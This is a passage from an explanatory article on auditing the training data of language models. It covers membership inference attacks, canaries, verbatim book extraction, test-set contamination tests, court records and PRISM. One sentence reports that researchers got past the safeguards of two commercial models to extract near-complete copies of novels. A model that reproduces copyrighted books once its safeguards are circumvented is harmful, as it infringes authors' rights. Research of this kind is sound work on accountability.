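The order of the reference model's training data hardly matters, but a reference model that was not trained on the mid-training data does much worse. An outsider who had to guess the developer's data would probably get results between these two cases.

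Every attack without a reference was within 0.07 of chance. The zlib attack reached only 0.517, although Shi, Xiang and colleagues had found it the best on OLMo-Detect. Banaei and colleagues think these attacks mainly measure how predictable a document is, and their pairing removed most of the difference in predictability.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of document. In this table the reference is the twin, and each group has its own threshold:

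| Documents | Pairs | Effect (nats per token) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange posts | 1,000 | +0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training copy | 600 | +0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages newer than the training data | 1,000 | +0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 1,982 | +0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Opening parts of arXiv papers | 250 | +0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

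Training had about the same effect on forum posts as on arXiv papers, but the posts were far easier to detect. If scores are normally distributed, these AUCs imply that the effect varied almost three times as much among papers as among posts. Longer excerpts didn't solve the problem, since for papers of at least 4,096 tokens, scoring everything after that point added almost nothing to the AUC.

One refinement, dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise, raised the TPR from 3.8% to 8.8%, and to 31.4% with a separate threshold for each kind of document. But even in a pool where half the documents were members, and with false accusations limited to about 5%, this "standardized" score identified only about 54 of the 4,832 members with the same procedure for all documents, while the plain score identified none.

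### Attacks with 128 reference models

A single reference model might be too few. Hayes and Shumailov tested this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a common pool, so each text was a member for some models but not others. Their LiRA attack could then compare the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models.

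For models trained for one pass on an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and only 0.553 for the largest. More reference models would hardly have helped, because going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%. Repetition made more difference, and training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

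Many individual decisions were also unstable. The attack's probability of recognising a member was often close to one half, and it varied considerably between training runs. Changing the random seed, and with it the order of the data, could turn a "member" verdict into a "non-member" one, so a court could hardly rely on such a verdict.

The most confident verdicts were more accurate but still often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members, while picking at random would have given about 500. Even the easiest of these members to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce a 50-token continuation.

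*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly concludes that, for models well protected against overfitting, LiRA's precision drops substantially when members are rare, but its scores are still useful for ranking texts.

Banaei and colleagues got a higher AUC with one reference model, perhaps because the twin shared nearly all of the target's training data, whereas LiRA's reference models each trained on a different random half of the pool. The two experiments also used different models and texts, so the gap may have other causes.

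### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one to 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32. The TPR at 1% FPR rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition and the threshold depended on one or two documents. At eight copies, precision would be only 13% if 0.2% of the documents were members.

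The finished model gives a misleading impression of forgetting. Documents inserted early had about the same final effect as documents inserted late, which suggests that the model forgot nothing. But checkpoints from along the way told Banaei and colleagues otherwise:

| When the document appeared | Effect soon afterwards | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 updates | 0.0843 | 21% |
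| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Multiplying across each row gives about 0.018. The early documents had a larger initial effect on the model because the learning rate was still high, but that effect had longer to fade than the late documents' smaller one, which had little time to fade. The products nearly match because of this particular learning-rate schedule, and a different schedule could make early documents much harder or easier to detect than late ones.

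Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official post-training recipe. Tuning on instructions and answers reduced the effect from 0.0221 to 0.0155, but training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 0.0199. After reinforcement learning it was 0.0196, 89% of the original. The AUC fell to 0.697 and the TPR rose slightly, to 4.7%.

So the evidence remains after post-training, but the pairs that show it most strongly change. The correlation between pairs' differences before and after the full recipe was only 0.32. Forum posts lost most of their advantage, as their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

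### Spillover from similar documents

The held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, although neither model had trained on them. Inserted papers gained 0.0232 more than their partners, for a total of about 0.065. Nearly two-thirds of that total was therefore unrelated to their own presence in the training data.

The likely reason is that the treated model had trained on many other arXiv papers. These made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, and training on them would have made the vocabulary and format of any new paper more predictable. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained only 0.0107 and held-out forum posts 0.0066. Some of the shift could come from technical differences between the two runs, such as hardware, but these wouldn't easily explain why arXiv papers shifted most.

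As with dates in WikiMIA, the measured gain has two parts:

$$\text{gain} = \Delta_{\text{similar texts}} + \Delta_{\text{membership}}$$

An auditor who has only the suspect document and a reference model can measure only the sum of the two parts. To separate them, the auditor must also measure non-members of the same kind, which have the first part but not the second.

Without matched non-members, an audit can produce many false positives. By a textbook calculation, 1% of non-members should have a standardized score above 2.33, but in this experiment 48% did. A publisher relying on that threshold would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on about half of the non-member articles.

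Testing more documents makes this worse, because random noise averages out over a large collection while spillover pushes all the documents in the same direction. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with a set of forum posts. The model had trained on neither, but the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

### One document or a whole collection

With properly matched non-members, pooling is very effective. Suppose an auditor has $n$ pairs and wants an 80% chance of detecting training on them (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of pairs required is roughly

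$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here $d$ is 0.0221 / 0.0309, or about 0.71, which gives 12.3. Thirteen pairs are therefore enough. When Banaei and colleagues drew 13 pairs at random from their data, the test succeeded 81% of the time.

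The same scores that detect fewer than one document in 25 can thus show whether a small collection was in the training data. A writer with a few dozen essays can test this much more reliably than someone with one. But 13 pairs is close to a best case. With the public checkpoint as reference, $d$ falls to 0.27 and the test needs 87 pairs.

Maini and colleagues had proposed a test for collections in 2024, which they called dataset inference. Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer trained on their published chapters. The novelist supplies these chapters along with similar text that the developer can't have obtained, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's loss then does the following:

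1. Split both sets in two.
2. Score the texts in the first halves with 52 attacks, many of them close variants of each other.
3. Fit a linear regression to find the mix of attacks that best separates the suspect chapters from the drafts.
4. Apply this mix to the second halves and test whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Maini and colleagues use the regression because no single attack works on every kind of text. They repeat the procedure for ten random splits and combine the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the developer hadn't used the text.

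They tested the method on Pythia models, with up to 1,000 texts in each group. It distinguished training text from held-out text in all 20 parts of the Pile, with combined p-values below 0.1 and often around $10^{-30}$. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. It produced no false positives when both groups were held-out text. The way they combine p-values makes the 0.1 threshold stricter than it sounds, since ten splits with a p-value of 0.02 each give a combined value of 0.18, which is above the threshold.

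These sample sizes are consistent with the later experiment. The best attack that Banaei and colleagues found without a reference had an AUC of 0.566. If scores follow bell curves, an attack with that AUC needs about 220 members and as many unmatched non-members of the same kind for 80% power. Having a twin for each member accounts for most of the difference between needing hundreds of texts and needing 13 pairs.

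Dataset inference works only if the drafts are comparable with the published chapters. Maini and colleagues call this its central limitation, though they think drafts are a natural source of suitable text. I expect problems with drafts because editors correct mistakes and smooth out sentences, which may make published prose more predictable to any model. The regression would learn this difference as readily as one due to membership. But if a draft is almost identical to the published chapter, the model has in effect trained on both, and the test may find nothing. The Pile avoided these problems because its held-out portion is a random sample.

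### From a 1B model to frontier models

These figures come from one model with about a billion parameters and one stage of its training. Frontier models are larger and train on more data. Wei and colleagues found that their larger models memorised more from the same number of copies, but that both sizes memorised less when the corpus grew. When Hayes and Shumailov increased model size and data together, the AUC fluctuated without a clear trend. The TPR of 3.8% could therefore be too high or too low for a frontier model.

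Mid-training is also a favorable stage for detection because it comes late. In Banaei and colleagues' run, the effect of a document fell to 19% of its peak after another 12,000 to 16,000 updates, or roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens. Much pre-training text is followed by trillions more tokens, so its trace is probably fainter unless the text appeared many times, but Banaei and colleagues couldn't afford to re-run pre-training to test this. They placed each inserted document at the start of a training window and scored it in the same position, which may have made detection easier.

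The 89% that survived post-training is also specific to the training recipe. OLMo 2 1B's reinforcement learning used about 37,000 prompts, and frontier developers probably use far more. More post-training could weaken the trace further, or only change which documents leave one.

Spillover is more likely to occur in frontier models too, though its size there is unknown. A frontier model has trained on huge numbers of news articles, novels and scientific papers, so it should predict a new one well whether or not that particular text was in its training data. Measuring the spillover would require a second frontier model trained without the texts in question.

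## What can be established about the training data of closed models

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* argues that a publisher who can't retrain a closed model without a disputed article can't estimate how often an attack would falsely indicate that the model was trained on it.

The paper makes the argument precise with an imaginary coin flip. Suppose the developer has collected a dataset $D$ that includes the article $x$, then flips a coin to decide whether to delete $x$ before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the attack flags $x$ if the developer deleted it:

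$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right]$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $T$ is the attack's score and $S$ is the range of scores that count as "member". The probability is taken over all the models that the developer might have produced by training without $x$. The publisher has only one model and doesn't know whether it was trained without $x$.

Publishers can instead run the attack on other texts that the model hasn't trained on and count how many it flags, but this doesn't measure how often the attack would flag a particular text $x$ if the model were trained without it. Suppose that a model trained without $x$ has a loss on $x$ of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on randomness in training, and a loss of 1 on every comparison text. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags a comparison text, so its false-positive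 rate seems to be 0, but for $x$ it is 50%. This example is artificial, but Hayes and Shumailov found that changing the random seed could change whether an attack flagged a text.

Suitable comparison texts are also hard to find. Newspaper articles from just before and just after the cutoff are similar, but the developer may have last scraped the newspaper a year earlier. In that case, none of the supposed members would be in the training data, and the test would find no sign of membership.

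Unpublished drafts have a subtler problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write. This affects a model's training data even if the developer leaves the text itself out. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained without the book would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia use that name often.

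The argument applies only to outsiders. They cannot know the error rate, but a suspicious score may still be a good reason to investigate further. A developer could check its own records, and a court could order it to hand them over.

### Randomly chosen canaries

A publisher who plans ahead can get a known error rate. Before putting an article online, the publisher draws a random string, such as a nine-digit number, and hides it in the page's code. Later, the publisher ranks the model's loss on that number against its loss on the other numbers that could have come up, and claims membership only if the real one is among the best $k$. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible numbers, then

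$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

To see why, take any model that didn't train on the number, however it behaves. At most $k$ numbers can be in its top $k$, and the publisher's draw didn't depend on the model, so the chance of having drawn one of those numbers is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. In practice, the publisher could draw 99 alternatives at random and check that the real number ranks above them all, which limits the false-positive rate to 1%.

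The number has to be drawn at random, and nobody else should repeat or react to it. A judge would presumably also want the draw recorded before publication, because otherwise the publisher could pick a number that the model happens to predict well.

Canaries can easily miss a document that was in the training data. The developer may strip out hidden text, and a single exposure usually has only a small effect on the model. Ranking canaries also requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Adding canaries to a document doesn't help with copies that a developer has already collected.

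A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. The publisher uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then has a language model produce text with slightly more green words than expected by chance. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour green words, and the publisher can calculate the probability of that happening by chance. The same paper reports that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That might be realistic for a small fine-tuning set, but no single publisher could supply 5% of a pre-training corpus.

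### Word-for-word reproduction

For text that is already public, the best evidence an outsider can get is usually the text itself. If a model writes out hundreds of words of a novel when given only the opening, coincidence is not a serious explanation. The paper gives a rough limit on the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts the auditor tries, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of plausible outputs. Suppose each word had only two equally plausible choices. A 100-word passage would then have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, plausible versions. An auditor who tried 10,000 prompts would get the right version by luck about once in $10^{26}$ audits.

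In practice, nobody can count the plausible outputs, and they aren't equally likely, but the formula explains the usual requirements that the output be long and hard to guess and that the prompts be short and few. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeats a string from its prompt, that proves nothing about its training data.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words and very small gaps. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

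| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't show which one memorised most. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and restarting at each chapter recovered more text.

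As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' stated cutoffs. No model could continue even its opening.

Most attempts on the other books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, was known to have memorised. A novelist who tried this on their own obscure book would probably recover nothing. But a low percentage can still be strong evidence, since 4% of the *Harry Potter* book is about 3,200 words.

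These results show that the wording of the passages was in the training data, but not which copy the developer used. All the older books were in Books3, the collection of pirated books, and people also quote famous novels widely online. Near copies and overlapping fragments can even let a model complete a short text that its developer had removed from the training data, though they are a poor explanation for a model reproducing thousands of words in a row. If the model reproduced a misprint found in only one edition, that could help identify the source.

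Reproducing a book's plot is much weaker evidence that a model was trained on the book than reproducing its text. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones*, but nothing it wrote matched the book's text closely enough to count. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia.

### A preference for the published order

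Test sets allow another kind of proof, because the order of their questions is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should have no reason to prefer the published order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They divide the questions into blocks, and for each block $B_i$ they calculate

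$$s_i = \log p(B_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{\pi}\,\log p(\pi(B_i))$$

where $\pi$ is a random shuffle of the questions in the block. If the average $s_i$ is reliably above zero, the model prefers the published order.

Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. The test missed all three sets inserted once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven sets inserted at least 10 times, with p-values below $10^{-10}$. In further experiments, detection became reliable at around four copies.

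The low false-positive rate depends on the order being arbitrary. MMLU consists of 57 separate tests, and Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 because their method flagged models known not to have trained on those tests, including GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. They recommend that anyone who publishes a test set shuffle it first and say so.

One test for contamination checks whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark's published order than to shuffled orders. It found little sign of contamination in Llama 2, Mistral 7B and three other open models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual benchmark, used the same method and had more positive results. It flagged four test sets, including XQuAD, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. XQuAD's published order keeps questions about the same passage together, so a model might assign it higher probability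 even without having seen the test set. However, the method did not flag the base version of Gemma, which makes it less likely that this explains all the positive results.

This test needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work on many closed models. It can show that a model trained on a test set in its published order, but it can't show which individual questions the model trained on. It would probably miss the contamination if the developer had shuffled the questions before training, even if they weren't trying to hide it.

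### The O'Reilly audit of GPT-4o

Older books contain no canaries, and a model may not reproduce text it was trained on. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tried to detect training without either kind of evidence, using 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that O'Reilly founded. The books have free previews, but most of their text is behind a paywall.

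The audit used a quiz called DE-COP. The researchers showed a model a paragraph from a book along with three paraphrases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked which was the original. They repeated the question with the four options in all 24 orders. They averaged the model's success rate for each book, and tested whether books it might have trained on had higher averages than books it couldn't have trained on.

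The labels came from publication dates. For GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, books from 2020 to 2022 were the suspected members and books from 2024 were the non-members. The researchers excluded books from 2023 and second editions that might repeat older text. These are the AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Paywalled text | Free previews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
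| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

The intervals are wide because there were so few books. After exclusions, the GPT-4o test compared 19 suspected books with five unseen ones, so each unseen book accounts for a fifth of the AUC. One unusually easy or hard book among those five could change the result a lot. Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's use of non-public data has "increased significantly", but the intervals for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo overlap too much to strongly support that conclusion.

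When the test used individual paragraphs instead of whole books, GPT-4o's AUC on paywalled text was 0.64, with a much narrower interval of 0.63 to 0.66. This narrow interval is misleading because the nearly 2,000 unseen paragraphs come from the same five books.

Rosenblat and colleagues knew that dates could distort the comparison, so they used GPT-4o mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, as a control. They argue that if the older books were easier to recognise just because of their age, both models should have done better on them.

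This check is sensible but not strong enough. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, picked the original in only 57% of questions about unseen books, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Rosenblat and colleagues accept that GPT-4o mini may be too small to remember the books. If so, it may also be too small to show the effect of dates. In Duan and colleagues' test on Wikipedia articles, dates had a larger effect on larger models.

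The audit by Rosenblat and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that GPT-4o trained on paywalled O'Reilly text, but it doesn't establish that the model trained on any particular book. It also can't show how OpenAI might have got the text, because all the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, and users may have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT. Rosenblat and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

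Attacks on newer closed models have the same weakness. SimMIA's high scores on WikiMIA-25, for example, also come from labels based on dates.

### Training on rewritten text

A developer could also make detection harder by rewriting texts before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called SAGE. A language model writes three paraphrases of each prose section, and SAGE keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. A stronger version, SAGE-R, also removes headings, names, numbers and dates.

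They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B for three passes on texts from five sources, either in the original wording or rewritten, then ran the attacks on the original wording. These are the results for the reference attack, the most successful one, on Wikipedia articles:

| Text used for training | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.903 | 16.4% |
| SAGE | 0.752 | 7.3% |
| SAGE-R | 0.572 | 2.0% |

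The averages over eight attacks and all five sources were about 0.68, 0.58 and 0.53. Rewriting didn't seem to make the training less useful, since the models trained on SAGE's paraphrases did slightly better on questions about the content than those trained on the originals.

These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the attacks still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewriting. They argue that the attacks are still not reliable evidence, because rewriting shifts the scores and an outsider can't know where to set the threshold.

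Ertan and colleagues' argument depends partly on what counts as a member. If the developer trained only on a paraphrase, the original article is strictly a non-member, and a lower score is correct. They want a test that gives the original and the paraphrase similar scores, because copyright can cover more than exact wording. But such a test would be worse at showing whether the developer trained on a particular version.

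The experiment also used fine-tuning on a small collection, which usually leaves much stronger traces than a single pass through a pre-training corpus.

### Court records and public disclosures

A lawsuit can force developers to share some of the records that outsiders lack. In discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can ask for download logs, lists of files and internal messages. If these records link a file to a particular model's training run, they establish that the model was trained on that file.

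*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors in 2024, shows that such records can be much more useful than tests on a model. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court's decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither the plaintiffs in this case nor those in the similar *Kadrey v. Meta* had convincing evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

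The judge in *Bartz* found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In July 2026, another judge approved a settlement of about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anyone can look up a title on the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

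A book's presence on the settlement list is good evidence that Anthropic had a copy. The Associated Press describes the listed books as used to train Claude, but the ruling against Anthropic was about how it acquired them. A listing therefore doesn't show which Claude models trained on the book, if any did. A book's absence from the list is even weaker evidence about training, since Anthropic acquired millions of books and the settlement covers only a fraction of them.

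Evidence of reproduction may matter more in other courts. A German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music-rights organisation, finding that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. Ahmed and colleagues described that ruling as under appeal in January 2026.

Public disclosures are usually less specific than court records:

- **EU summaries.** The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training". The European Commission's 2025 template asks for the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual works. A summary can therefore establish that a developer used a named dataset or website. For other data it gives only a category, such as licensed text.
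- **California's AB 2013.** This law required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets by January 1, 2026. It has to cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected the data. This may identify a dataset, but a developer that describes its sources broadly reveals only a category. The collection dates could help researchers who need a training cutoff.
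- **Contamination statements.** Some developers report in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, whether they searched the training data for test questions. A good search can settle membership for a test set and sometimes for individual questions, but outsiders have to trust the developer. Oren and colleagues note that such filtering has failed because of bugs, that it often covers only selected tests, and that some developers published no contamination study at all.

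A disclosure that names a dataset doesn't establish that the model was trained on every document in it, because the developer may have filtered out some documents, removed duplicates or used only a sample. If a summary lists a newspaper's website, an article from that site is only a plausible member, like an old Wikipedia page in WikiMIA.

### Showing that a model did not train on a text

A developer can't show that it didn't use a text by pointing to a failed attack. None of the four commercial models that Ahmed and colleagues tested could continue *The Duchess War*, a novel in Books3, but the developers may still have trained on it. Shetty and colleagues trained a small model further on several datasets, then ran Maini and colleagues' dataset inference on five of them. At a threshold of 0.05, the test missed three, even though all five were known to be in the training data.

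Their own method, PRISM, looks for positive evidence of absence. It relies on the idea that models that haven't trained on a set of documents will find roughly the same ones difficult, while training on the documents changes that ranking. The method has four steps:

1. Find a reference model $R$ that didn't train on the documents, for example because its cutoff is earlier than their release.
2. Train a copy of $R$ on the documents while teaching it to imitate the target model $T$. This copy, $C$, stands in for a target that has trained on them.
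3. Score every document with Min-K%++ under all three models, and rank the documents by score.
4. Compare the rankings by calculating

$$\Delta = \rho(R,T) - \rho(C,T)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If $\Delta$ is reliably above zero, the target ranks the documents more like the model that hasn't trained on them. PRISM treats that as evidence of non-membership. Any other result is inconclusive.

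Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets. It correctly ruled out training on the data for four Pythia models, and never ruled it out for the one that had trained on the data. For that model, it also ruled out training on held-out parts of seven of the datasets, and was inconclusive for the eighth.

However, the result depends on the reference model. PRISM's successful tests on a 410-million-parameter model that had trained on the data used a reference model with 1 billion parameters. With a reference of 70 million or 160 million parameters, PRISM wrongly cleared the model for three of the four datasets tested. A wrong clearance is the worst mistake such a method can make, because it would support a developer's false denial.

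PRISM cleared models of up to 6.9 billion parameters using a smaller reference model, but Shetty and colleagues had no versions of those larger models trained on the data, so they couldn't measure how often the method would wrongly clear one. The same problem would arise with a frontier model, since any clean open reference would probably be much weaker. Measuring the error rate would require a version of the frontier model trained on the documents, which only the developer could make.

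PRISM also needs the target model's full next-token probabilities. It works best with at least 150 documents, and it assumes that the developer trained on either all of them or none. It could be useful to a developer who gives an auditor special access, but it can't show that an individual article was left out of the training data.

Post-cutoff text is still the only broad class of text that outsiders can call unseen, provided that the stated cutoff covers every stage of training and the model hasn't changed since.

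The table lists the evidence needed for different claims about a closed model:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on a page containing a canary | A canary drawn at random before publication, which the model ranks far above the alternatives | Only if the publisher planned ahead and the model's token probabilities are available |
| The model trained on the wording of a passage | A long, nearly exact reproduction from a short prompt | Sometimes, mostly for famous works |
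| The developer used a particular copy of a text | Records of where the file came from, or an error unique to that copy in the model's output | Rarely without a lawsuit |
| The model trained on a test set | A clear preference for its published order, if that order is arbitrary, or a reliable search by the developer | Only with token probabilities or the developer's help |
| The model trained on an ordinary article that it can't reproduce | Training records, or comparable models trained without the article | Only through a court or the developer |
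| The developer had a copy of a book | Download records or an admission | Sometimes, from court cases |
| The developer used a website or dataset | A disclosure that names it | Yes, if the developer has published one |
| The model did not train on an older dataset | Complete training records, or a test like PRISM with a clean and capable reference model | Not without the developer's help |
| The model did not train on a recent text | Proof that the text is newer than the cutoff for every stage of training | Yes, if the stated cutoff is right and the model hasn't changed |
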